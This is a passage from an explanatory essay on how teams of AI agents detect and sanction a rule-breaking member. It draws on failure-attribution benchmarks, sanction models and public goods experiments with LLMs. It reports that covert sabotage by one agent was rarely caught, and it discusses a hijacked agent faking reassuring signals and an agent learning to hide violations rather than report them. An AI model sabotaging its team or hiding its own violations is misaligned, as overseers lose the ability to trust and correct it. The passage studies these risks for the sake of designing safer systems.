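The researchers compared this with a single LLM that read the whole log. They tested both on 121 failures from the Who&When benchmark, in which human experts had identified the responsible agent. They also planted faults in two other systems. RehabTeam plans treatment for simulated children with cerebral palsy, using three LLM agents and a walking robot. TradingAgents has twelve agents that make investment decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right components.

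The table also includes a shorter version of the protocol, in which the agents skip step 3 and vote independently.

| Test | Model | Single LLM | Full protocol | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 57.9% | 55.4% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| RehabTeam | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 42.0% | 63.3% |
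| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 18.7% | 30.7% |
| TradingAgents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 66.7% | 85.3% |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 48.0% | 83.3% |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The single LLM lost to the full protocol in eight of the nine comparisons and to independent voting in all nine. On RehabTeam and TradingAgents, the agents did better when they didn't talk to each other before voting.

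In TradingAgents, one data feed contained financial results from the future, an oddity unrelated to the planted faults. Agents that voted independently usually accused the real culprit or nobody. When agents read before voting that many of their peers had flagged the analyst who used that feed, they often accused the analyst as well as their own suspect. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. Sharing the reports reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B. Letting agents question one another recovered some of this loss, but accuracy stayed well below that of independent voting.

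Combining the agents' independent votes helped even though all the agents in each test ran on the same model, which could have made their errors as correlated as the forecasters'. But each agent had its own role and view of the session. The self-review also helped. Before it, GPT-OSS 20B agents accused an average of 7.6 of the 15 components of TradingAgents. Afterwards, 55% of them accused nobody, and the accusations from the rest were almost always right.

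Drones A, B and C should therefore each record a judgement about D before hearing the others' opinions. They can still share raw observations, such as D's position, if one of them couldn't have seen it.

These results have several weaknesses as evidence for peer enforcement:

- **The single LLM was a weak opponent.** Most of the Who&When teams had three agents, and choosing one at random would have been right about 36% of the time. The single LLM scored between 30.6% and 40.5%.
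- **The vote count had help.** The program in step 5 knew how many components were at fault and always named that many, while the single LLM could answer that nothing had failed. This may explain part of the difference.
- **Every session contained a fault.** The tests therefore don't show how often the agents would accuse an innocent teammate. If only 2% of episodes contain a violation, a protocol that always names a culprit would make a false accusation in the other 98%.
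- **Covert sabotage was very hard to find.** In one scenario, an agent appeared to do its job of arguing for an investment while undermining the case. The full protocol identified it in only 3 of 51 runs.
- **Some causes went unnoticed.** In 50 trials where a parent's pressure on the medical team was at least part of the problem, the full protocol found the exact cause 31 times with DeepSeek, 5 times with GPT-OSS 120B and never with GPT-OSS 20B.

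The protocol is also slow and takes a lot of computation. On RehabTeam and TradingAgents, independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the single LLM. On TradingAgents, the full protocol used about 80 to 110 times as many. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran it only after a session had ended, when it would be too late to stop D.

Finding the responsible agent is also easier than finding its mistake. Who&When contains 184 failure logs, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), and experts marked both the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested was much less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. Peers that know only that D was responsible may not be able to tell it what to do differently.

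A failure may have more than one culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that LLMs seem bad at attributing failures partly because benchmarks accept only one answer, when the same failure can have several reasonable explanations. Suppose B forgot to pass on the message that the airport had reopened, and D didn't check before flying south. If the team votes for one culprit, it could punish D and do nothing to stop B from forgetting the next message.

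## What a team can do to a member that breaks the rules

Once A, B and C have worked out that D broke the airport rule, they have to choose a response. Designers of agent teams have borrowed most of their sanctions from human societies, but fines and shame have no effect on a machine that has nothing to lose.

### Kinds of sanction

In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues drew on law, sociology and psychology to sort sanctions into types. They define a sanction as a reaction to someone breaking or keeping a norm, intended mainly to promote compliance. Both fines and thanks can therefore be sanctions.

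In their example, three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, go on vacation and sell their spare solar power together in an energy market. Their broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 in the month, and $0.02 if they don't. Each promises at least 350. Mary hasn't had her panel serviced, and it fails. If it produces nothing and the others supply exactly 350 each, the group earns $14 instead of $52.50.

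Nardin and colleagues describe the possible reactions along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | In the energy market | Among the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punish, reward, incapacitate, guide or enable | John and Joseph suggest regular servicing to Mary (guide) | B sends D a corrected map |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | A regulator fines the energy provider 1–5% of its monthly profit (formal) | Two drones use a clause in the team's contract to reassign D's sector |
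| Locus | Directed at oneself or at others | Mary blames herself (oneself) | D marks its own positioning as unreliable |
| Mode | Direct or indirect | John and Joseph tell others that Mary is unreliable (indirect) | B warns C about D's reports |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | The neighbours thank George for standing in for John (positive) | B raises its rating of C after an accurate report |
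| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | John and Joseph quietly trust Mary less (unnoticeable) | C stops using D's reports without telling it |

Punishment and reward give the target a reason to behave differently, while the other purposes affect what it can do. Guidance tells it how to comply, and enablement gives it the opportunity or means to do so. Incapacitation makes a violation impossible, but only temporarily, unlike regimentation.

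Nardin and colleagues classify 20 sanctions in their example: ten punish, seven reward, two incapacitate and one guides. That mix suits a market of people and firms that want money and a good reputation, but a drone may not be motivated by either.

Making a sanction discernible to its target involves a trade-off. John might hide his loss of trust in Mary to avoid a quarrel, but then she can't connect it with the panel she neglected. Similarly, C can ignore D's reports without telling D. This avoids alerting an attacker who controls D, but if D is honest, it won't find out that it has a fault.

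### Deciding whether to respond

Nardin and colleagues also divide sanctioning into five capabilities. A Detector notices that someone has broken or kept a norm. An Evaluator decides whether and how to respond, and an Executor carries out the decision. A Controller records the result, and a Legislator revises the rules. They draw on two stores of information, "De Jure" for the official norms and sanctions and "De Facto" for the record of how agents have responded in the past. One agent can have all five capabilities, or a team can share them out.

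An Evaluator may also decide to do nothing, which many earlier systems did not allow because they attached a fixed penalty to each violation. In the energy market, John does nothing about Mary's failure because she has always been reliable. Joseph has no experience of her, so he looks at what people usually do in such cases and warns others about her. Neighbours can tolerate this difference, but it would cause trouble among drones if B kept relying on D's map while C ignored it.

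Joseph then checks whether his warning has stopped Mary from finding other partners. If it has, he values that kind of sanction more highly. This is a poor test because it measures how much the sanction hurt Mary, not whether she has serviced her panel. Drones that learned this way would become good at isolating teammates. Elsewhere, Nardin and colleagues have the Controller monitor the sanctioned agent's later behaviour, which is closer to what a team needs to know.

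*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* turns much of this model into working software. Each agent carries its own norms and sanction rules, written in a language called NPL(s), and decides for itself what to apply. A rule that B carries about D might look like this:

```
norm n1: outside_sector(d)
   -> obligation(d, outside_sector(d), explained(d), '30 seconds')
   if unfulfilled: sr1 .

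sanction-rule sr1: not radio_jammed
   -> sanction(d, ignore_reports) .
```

When D is outside its sector, it must explain why within 30 seconds unless it goes back first. If D does neither in time, B checks the sanction rule, which applies only if nobody is jamming the radio. Because the rule is separate from the norm, C can attach a different response to the same norm. The language only determines that a sanction is due, and an agent or part of the environment has to carry it out.

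The worked example is a laboratory plant that fills yoghurt bottles. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid flows, a unit agent runs the filling station, and a plant agent hands out the orders. Their sanctions depend on an agent's "image", which is a rating based on direct experience of it, and on how many violations it has committed in a row:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The valve agent's image falls below a threshold | The unit agent has it adjust its estimate of the flow |
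| The valve agent commits three violations in a row | The unit agent has it start the valve's self-cleaning |
| The unit agent's image falls below a threshold | The plant agent adjusts that image |
| The unit agent commits five violations in a row | The plant agent stops considering it for orders, and calls for a human to repair the station |

Requiring several violations in a row protects an innocent agent from random errors. If a sensor wrongly flags 5% of good bottles, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags three good bottles in a row is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. But if the sensor always reads low, it will flag a good valve three times in three bottles. The method also assumes that the team can safely wait. A few badly filled bottles do little harm, but a team would not let D enter the airport zone five times before acting.

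The plant example is weak evidence that team members can enforce rules on each other. Sanctions pass down a hierarchy, from plant to unit to valve, so no agent checks the plant agent. The software also assumes that every agent carries out the sanctions it receives, and it had not yet been tested in the real plant.

### Horns, habits and signals

Most of what regulates people's behaviour is less formal than a sanction rule. In *Toward an Ontology of Regulation*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2007) collected more than 220 concepts for things that constrain or promote behaviour, from laws and promises to the placement of doorways. They wanted to help people, software agents and robots work together, and argued that regulation makes this possible by making all of them more predictable.

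According to Feltovich and colleagues, people coordinate in four main ways, each of which has an equivalent among the drones:

- **Agreement.** B and D swap sectors by radio.
- **Convention.** Every drone gives way to the one with less battery, because that is the usual practice.
- **Precedent.** D left its sector an hour ago to film a cliff and nobody objected, so it does so again.
- **Salience.** A flare goes up in sector 2, and B doesn't need anyone to tell it where to look.

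Waiving a sanction is risky because it can set a precedent. If B says nothing when D leaves its sector, D may reasonably take this as permission to do it again. B can avoid this by saying "That was fine this once, but tell us next time."

Enforcement also has to be fast enough for the activity. Feltovich and colleagues note that the police and courts may take a long time to deal with a speeding driver, while other drivers honk at once when someone cuts in. Traffic may normally run at ten over the speed limit, and drivers react only when someone goes beyond what they will tolerate. A drone team needs similar tolerances, but its designer has to choose them. The team might ignore a drone that drifts 20 metres into a neighbour's sector but allow no leeway at the airport boundary.

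Most people accept that breaking a rule is sometimes justified, as when a driver speeds to get an accident victim to hospital. Feltovich and colleagues considered such judgements a daunting challenge for the software agents of 2007, which had limited perception and reasoning and struggled to take context into account. Spelling out every exception doesn't solve the problem, because each qualification contains new words that someone has to interpret. LLM agents read context much better, but they can use the same ability to justify exceptions they shouldn't make.

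Signals can make some sanctions unnecessary. In an earlier paper, *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues described ten kinds of signal that the biologist W. J. Smith found in almost all vertebrates. An animal uses one of them to reassure its group that it still belongs when its behaviour might suggest otherwise, such as when it is about to forage alone. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that agents could do the same when they leave their normal location or activity. For example, D could send "Leaving sector 4 for four minutes, still searching." Another signal shows indecision, and a confused drone could use it to ask for help before doing something that looked like a violation.

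A reassuring message from a drone proves little, because a hijacked drone can send one too. But if drones that haven't been hijacked nearly always send one, a drone that leaves without sending one is much more suspicious.

### Ostracism and gossip

*A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) proposed a way for agents to ostracise a peer that breaks the norms, without any central authority. The ostracised agent can no longer interact with anyone, so it loses everything it would have gained from future interactions. This punishment doesn't require anyone to collect a fine or confine the agent. According to Nardin and colleagues, agents monitor one another, share what they find, use it to build a measure of reputation, and exclude agents that break norms repeatedly.

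In a network where members pass on one another's messages, refusing to deal with D isn't enough. D's neighbours must also refuse to relay for it. Suppose that D has $k$ neighbours, and that each of them enforces the exclusion with probability $s$, independently of the others. The probability that D is completely cut off is $s^k$:

| Share of members that enforce | 1 neighbour | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours |
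|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |

This simple calculation suggests that a well-connected member is hard to exclude unless nearly everyone takes part, because one lenient neighbour is enough to keep it in touch.

A team's ability to exclude a member also depends on how its members are connected. If all messages pass through A, then A can exclude D by itself, but it can also exclude B or C, and no one can exclude A without breaking up the team. A therefore has the power of a supervisor even if the rules don't grant it. If C can reach the operator only through D, expelling D also cuts off C, which has done nothing wrong, so the team should find C another route first.

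Gossip lets a member act on violations it hasn't seen. Nardin and colleagues distinguish an agent's image, which another agent forms from direct experience, from its reputation, which members build by sharing information. Reputation spreads a warning faster, but it also spreads mistakes and lies. A hostile D could accuse B before B accuses D. Suggested defences include giving less weight to reports from untrustworthy sources and basing reputation on several kinds of information.

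Even honest gossip can mislead when it is repeated. If B tells A and C that D is unreliable, and C passes this on to A, A has heard one opinion twice. A can recognise the repeat if each report includes its source and time, as in "B measured D 300 metres inside the zone at 12:04".

Members may also have a reason not to report a violation. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies communities in which people who learn of someone's guilt shun that person and go on cooperating among themselves. It finds that a victim may prefer to cheat someone else instead of truthfully reporting what happened. When exclusion is permanent, this temptation is so strong that ostracism supports no more cooperation than each pair of partners could sustain on their own. Ostracism can support more cooperation if the community tempers it with forgiveness.

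One explanation for the temptation is that every permanent exclusion leaves the victim with fewer partners, and so with less to lose by cheating the next one. Drones whose only goal is the search wouldn't face it. But if a designer gives each drone its own score that depends on its partners, the drones could have the same incentive to withhold information.

For a machine, forgiveness should depend on repair. A month of exclusion may give a person time to think things over, but it won't fix a drone's faulty positioning. D should return when someone has found and fixed the cause, and then start with work that its peers can easily check.

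A more basic limit is that ostracism only works on a member that needs the others. D doesn't need anyone's messages to fly into the airport zone. If A, B and C cut D off, they protect their map and plans but lose the chance to talk it into turning round. Aircraft are still at risk unless somebody warns the airport or D's autopilot stops it from crossing the boundary.

### From a question to expulsion

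The drones' possible responses to D differ in how much evidence they need and how much harm they do if D is innocent:

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost if D is innocent | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask D what it is doing | Any unexplained departure from the plan | A few seconds of attention | There is nothing to undo |
| Remind D of the rule | D is near a limit, by a peer's own measurement | D may turn away from something useful | Yes, apart from the lost time |
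| Take over D's task | Nobody is doing it, whatever the reason | Duplicated work, and less cover elsewhere | Yes, by handing it back |
| Distrust D's data | A peer has checked some of it and found it wrong | The team may ignore a real survivor | Partly, by going back over stored reports |
| Report D to a human | Positions, times and messages that a person can check | The operator's attention, and perhaps a needless recall | The report, yes, but not always what the operator does next |
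| Exclude D | Independent kinds of evidence that D endangers the team, and no milder response that would contain it | A quarter of the searchers, and any messages D was relaying | Only if the team has planned a way back |

There is a rough rule for when a response is worth its risk. Let $p$ be the probability that D really is a danger, $h$ the harm that the response would then prevent, and $c$ its cost if D is innocent. The team should act when:

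$$p\,h>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+h}$$

In the earlier example of imperfect monitors, a single alarm was correct about 27% of the time. Excluding D after one alarm therefore makes sense only if it would prevent at least 2.7 times as much harm as it would cause to an innocent D. Two independent alarms raised the probability to 87%, which lowers that threshold to about 0.15 times. But $h$ should include only the harm that a milder response wouldn't have prevented, which is often much less than all the harm D could do.

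A question is nearly always worth asking, provided that B asks for a fuller reply than "Understood." Feltovich and colleagues describe a good reply as one in which the receiver acknowledges the message, explains how it interpreted it and says what it will do next. D might answer, "You think I'm about to enter the airport zone. My map puts me two kilometres north of it. I'll hover." B now knows that one of them has a positioning fault, which it would not have learned from "Understood" alone.

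Taking over D's task needs the least agreement about D, because the mission rules require the others to cover sector 4 in any case. It isn't strictly a sanction, because it isn't meant to change what D does. Experiments with language-model teams have begun to measure the drawbacks of covering for a bad teammate.

The team can treat D's reports differently depending on the harm a false one could do. A false report of a survivor wastes another drone's trip, but if D falsely reports that an area is empty, someone may die there. The others can therefore check D's sightings as leads and search again any ground that D has marked as clear.

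The responses don't have to come in this order. If D is 40 seconds from the airport zone, B should warn the operator at once, especially if the link may drop, while A asks D to hover. If B suspects that an attacker controls D, a stern reminder may only show the attacker that the team has noticed. B would do better to quietly stop relying on D's data and report D.

### Whether a machine can be punished

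Feltovich and colleagues call the question of an agent's dedication to the group's work "moot" for all but a few software agents. They argue that it matters more whether an agent keeps to certain standards, such as reporting that it can't finish its task. Punishment has the same problem, because it depends on the target caring about what it loses or learning from the loss.

Some software does take penalties into account. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describes agents by Fagundes and colleagues that weigh the cost of a violation and the chance of detection before they decide whether to comply. If D gains $g$ from a violation, and its peers catch it with probability $q$ and impose a fine $f$, such an agent breaks the rule when:

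$$g>q\,f$$

If a shortcut saves D three minutes and its peers catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed the equivalent of six minutes. The fine deters D only if D knows about it and knows that it is breaking the rule. A drone whose map misplaces the airport will fly into the zone however large the fine is.

A fixed policy, at the other extreme, always responds to the same situation in the same way, whatever happened to the agent before. Suppose drone D's software takes the shortest path and has no input for fines or ratings. Fining D would not change its route, so its peers can only contain it, by limiting what it can reach or affect, and reallocate its work. A reminder helps only if the policy takes messages into account, and even then it gives D new information without changing the policy. A designer can test whether reminders work before launch by sending D one and checking whether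 it changes course.

This may be why the yoghurt plant's sanctions barely resemble punishment. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* presents them as intended to punish the valve or unit agent, but they recalibrate an estimate, clean a valve, update a rating, send orders elsewhere and call for repairs. All of these can help even if the agents don't care about anything.

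Reputation also remains useful when it can't shame a member. Nardin and colleagues cite Dellarocas's distinction between using reputation to deter bad conduct and using it to inform others what to expect. A low rating won't embarrass D, but it still gives C a reason not to depend on D's map.

LLM agents fall between these extremes. The underlying model normally stays the same during a mission, but the agent reads what its teammates write, so a rebuke can change what it does next. The effect may end when the rebuke drops out of the text the agent can see, and a fresh copy of the agent starts without it. An explanation is therefore likely to be more useful than a penalty. Nardin and colleagues report a simulation by Andrighetto and Villatoro that is consistent with this. Agents in it complied more when a penalty came with a signal that a norm existed and mattered than when it came alone.

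The people responsible for a machine can also be punished. The regulator in the energy market fines the company that supplies the power, and the company can respond by training its employees better. Similarly, D's manufacturer might fix D's positioning to avoid a fine, although that won't help in today's search.

An agent that learns during its work can learn from punishment, but it may learn the wrong thing. If D enters the airport zone, reports this and loses its sector as a result, it could learn to stay out of the zone or to stop reporting. If its peers rarely notice violations on their own, not reporting is the easier way to avoid the penalty. The team should therefore respond more mildly to a violation that D reports than to one that D hides.

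## Why a member would bear the cost of enforcement

If D weighs gains against losses, sanctions deter it only if the chance $q$ that its peers catch a violation, multiplied by the cost $f$ of the sanction, exceeds its gain $g$:

$$q\,f>g$$

Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence. If the peers also punish D with probability $w$ when it has done nothing wrong, D risks a sanction either way, and the condition becomes $(q-w)f>g$. If the team punished members regardless of what they did, $q$ would equal $w$ and the sanctions would deter nobody.

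The condition leaves out who catches and punishes the offending member. If B uses battery power to watch D, only B loses charge, but A and C benefit as much as B does when D stays out of the airport zone.

### A game with four players

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing.

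Suppose there are four players with 20 tokens each, and the multiplier is 1.6. Each token in the pot then returns 0.4 to every player, so a player who contributes $c_i$ ends the round with:

$$\pi_i=20-c_i+0.4\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4)$$

Each token put in the pot gains the group 0.6 tokens, but its contributor loses 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If D withholds its 20 tokens, D ends with 44, which is 12 more, and each of the others ends with 24.

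Now let the players punish one another after each round, at a price of 1 token for every 3 that the target loses. Cancelling D's gain of 12 takes 4 tokens, and a fifth would make withholding worse for D than contributing. Suppose B pays the 4 tokens, and D contributes again in the next round:

| | D | B | A and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| D withholds and nobody responds | 44 | 24 | 24 |
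| D withholds and B pays 4 tokens | 32 | 20 | 24 |
| Next round, D contributes again | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Each of the three peers gains 8 tokens in the next round compared with another round of withholding, regardless of who paid for the punishment. Because B paid, B is 4 tokens better off overall, while A and C are 8 better off. A and C are second-order free riders because they contribute to the pot but leave the cost of enforcement to B.

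B still gains by paying if nobody else will. The trouble is that it gains more if A or C pays, and they are in the same position. Suppose the three decide at the same moment, and each pays with probability $x$. Paying brings a certain net gain of 4, and not paying brings 8 if at least one of the other two pays. The two options are equally good when:

$$8\,\big[1-(1-x)^2\big]=4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx 0.29$$

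With three peers who each pay for enforcement with probability $x$, the chance that nobody pays is $(1-x)^3$, or about 35%. With nine peers who would each gain the same 8 tokens, that chance rises to about 46%. Adding potential enforcers can therefore make enforcement less likely.

Three changes to the example make paying less attractive:

- **Punishment may not work.** If D reforms with probability $p$ and only one more round follows, B should pay only if $8p>4$, so D must be more likely than not to reform.
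- **The game may be about to end.** In the last round, there are no future contributions to restore, so B pays 4 tokens for nothing.
- **D may retaliate.** If D spends 4 tokens on punishing B in return, B loses 12. Even if B's punishment is sure to work, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below one in three.

The peers could also punish A and C for not helping, but that costs tokens too, and someone would have to pay them.

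### What people do

People often punish even when they can't recover the cost. Fehr and Gächter found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) that punishment by peers sustains cooperation. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), they had people play six rounds without punishment and six with it, in new groups each round. The players knew they would never meet the same person twice.

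This removes the punisher's future gain. In the example, B would still pay 4 tokens, but strangers would each gain the 8 tokens from D's reform. People punished anyway. Contributions fell while punishment was impossible and rose quickly once it was available.

Given the choice, people also move to groups that allow sanctions. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran an experiment in which players chose each round between a group that could punish and reward its members and one that could do neither. Many players preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 92.9% were in the group with sanctions, where contributions were close to the maximum. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results and repeats the design with language models.

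Players may also punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game above for ten rounds in several societies and found that some players punished those who contributed a lot. They called this antisocial punishment, and its frequency varied between societies. One explanation, described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), is that free riders strike back at the cooperators who punished them. If contributing draws as much punishment as withholding, then $q=w$ in the deterrence condition, and sanctions only destroy tokens.

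Drones won't punish at their own expense unless a designer gives them a reason to.

### Paying the monitors

One option is to pay agents for enforcing the rules. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan, describes a token economy for agents that post content on a website. Posting costs a token, and agents earn tokens by finding posts that break the rules. The tokens are valuable only because agents need them to post. Fines don't fund the payments, because an agent could avoid a fine by leaving and returning under a new name.

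If a fraction $b$ of posts break the rules by accident, the mechanism works like this:

1. An agent that wants to post gives one token to another agent chosen at random.
2. It asks for a monitor. Every agent with fewer than $k$ tokens volunteers, and a random draw picks one.
3. If the monitor finds a violation, the post doesn't appear, and another randomly chosen agent that can afford it pays the monitor $1/b$ tokens.

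If one post in five breaks the rules, a monitor earns five tokens for each violation it finds, which averages one token per check. Paying only for violations matters because a monitor that earned a token for every check could report "no violation" without looking.

The number of tokens in circulation stays constant, and it has to be about right. If agents have too many tokens, nobody needs to earn more, so nobody volunteers. If they have too few, many can't afford to post.

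Checking everything isn't always worthwhile. Let the benefit of a post to its author be 1, the cost of a check $\alpha$, and the harm from a published violation $C$. For accidental violations, checking every post benefits the system as a whole when:

$$C>1+\frac{\alpha}{b}$$

If a check costs 0.1, the harm has to exceed 1.5 when one post in five is bad, and 11 when only one in a hundred is, because monitors then do far more checks for each violation they prevent.

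Deliberate violations need a different calculation. Suppose a bad post is worth $\kappa$ to its author, where $\kappa$ is more than 1, and a rejected post is worth nothing. An agent gains nothing by breaking the rules if monitors check a post with probability:

$$q\geq 1-\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

This is the deterrence condition at its break-even point, with a gain of $\kappa-1$ and a sanction of $\kappa$, the full value of the lost post. Monitors have to check half of all posts if a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one, and three quarters if it is worth four times as much.

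Since monitors earn nothing when nobody breaks the rules, the designer has to choose a small rate of violations to tolerate. The system checks more often when violations rise above that rate and less often when they fall below it. At a target of 1%, finding a violation pays 100 tokens. Oddly, the system relies on a steady supply of bad posts to keep its monitors interested.

The mechanism also has some protection against cheating. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent that has spent its tokens can't get more by leaving and rejoining. Two agents might agree that one will break a rule so that the other can collect the reward. But the system chooses both the monitor and the payer at random, so the pair would be as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

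The scheme has serious problems for the drones. The proofs apply to large populations, and the simulations suggest that about 1,000 agents are enough to keep the token economy very stable. With 100 agents, the deviations were about ten times larger, though perhaps still tolerable, but the drone team has only four members. The model also assumes that a monitor can prove a violation in negligible time, whereas B may have only a blurred glimpse of D. And tokens motivate B only if they buy something useful to it. If they bought time on a charging pad, B would have a reason to look for D's mistakes when it should be looking for survivors.

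### Giving agents a reason to punish

A designer can also build the motive into the agents. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) does this with agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. The agents share a public record of each occasion when one agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished.

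Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent receives an internal bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing behaviour that it predicts the group would not. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the size of the bonus. In the four-player game, an internal bonus worth more than 4 tokens would make B punish D even if A and C did nothing.

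In one test, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting only one colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. They could zap one another with a beam that froze the target for 25 time steps. A second zap soon afterwards removed the target for another 25 steps and took 10 points from it. In the other test, agents had to agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples would grow.

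On average, groups with the internal bonus coordinated better and earned more in both tests, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the improvement came from a change in when agents zapped each other.

However, the agents learned to enforce whatever the group happened to punish early. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. This would endanger the airport rule, because a team that happened to punish drones for taking the long way round would learn to enforce the short cut. The designer should fix the mission's constraints and let drones learn only minor norms, such as how far they may drift into a neighbour's sector.

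Enforcement may also deteriorate after it succeeds. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, because otherwise the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once agents stop misbehaving, a classifier gets no new examples of the misbehaviour and may no longer predict that the group punishes it. Another possibility is that cooperative agents still got zapped while the others were experimenting, and the classifiers learned to recommend zapping them.

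Making the record of sanctions public also helped. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than agents without the bonus, but worse than agents with the full record. Drones with an unreliable radio would be closer to the agents that learned only from what they had seen.

### Language models that can pay to punish

LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about human cooperation, so LLM agents might acquire the motive to enforce without special design. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested this with groups of seven agents running on the same model. As in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, the agents chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. They played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

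The table shows some of the results, with free riders defined as agents that contributed at most 5 tokens:

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
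| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group that couldn't punish it. But reasoning didn't always lead to free riding. On its medium setting, o3-mini had no free riders, and its agents contributed about half their tokens throughout. The high setting of o3-mini had only one run. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones.

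Every model preferred rewards to punishments, unlike the human players. This makes some sense because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment destroys four in total. However, a group has to keep paying rewards for as long as it wants cooperation, whereas the threat of punishment uses no tokens while everyone complies.

Teo tested whether punishment works on language models, using the same four-player game as the worked example. The players ran on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows average contributions in the last of ten rounds:

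| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | Varies between societies |
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| Qwen 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| Qwen 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| Qwen 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| Qwen 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

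Punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size. Part of the difference is that people had almost stopped contributing without punishment, so they had more room to improve. But the models' contributions also stayed level or rose from round to round, while people's fell. Teo concludes that the models pick a strategy to suit the type of game and don't revise it as they play. If so, fines would have little effect on how much they contribute.

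The attacks on high contributors don't look like revenge. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, and two of the three models that targeted high contributors did so from the first round, before any agent had been punished.

This is weak evidence about LLM agents in general because it comes from a single-author working draft on one older family of models. Whom the agents punished changed with the wording of the instructions as well as the size of the model, and the software recorded any decision it couldn't read as no punishment. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that LLM agents will punish the right teammate, or that the teammate will respond.

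### Agreeing on a rule first

Punishment may work better when a group has agreed on what the punishment is for. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied groups of agents that fish from a shared lake. If the agents take too much, the fish run out, and if they take too little, they starve. An agent can give up some of its own resources to punish another for overfishing.

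The first experiments used simple agents that follow fixed rules. Cooperation collapsed faster when punishment was switched off after 15 rounds than when it was left on. These agents sometimes copy the behaviour of higher earners, including how often they monitor. This can encourage second-order free riding, because an agent that leaves enforcement to others saves the cost, which makes others more likely to copy it.

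The LLM agents could also propose a group rule in ordinary language and vote on it each round. Groups that voted on a rule but couldn't learn from their more successful members lasted an average of 27.1 of a possible 50 rounds. Groups that could learn from one another but had no common rule lasted 17.6, and groups with neither lasted 16.2. Gupta and colleagues kept the other settings the same, so the agents could presumably still punish in all three cases. If so, the option to punish did little for groups that hadn't agreed on a rule.

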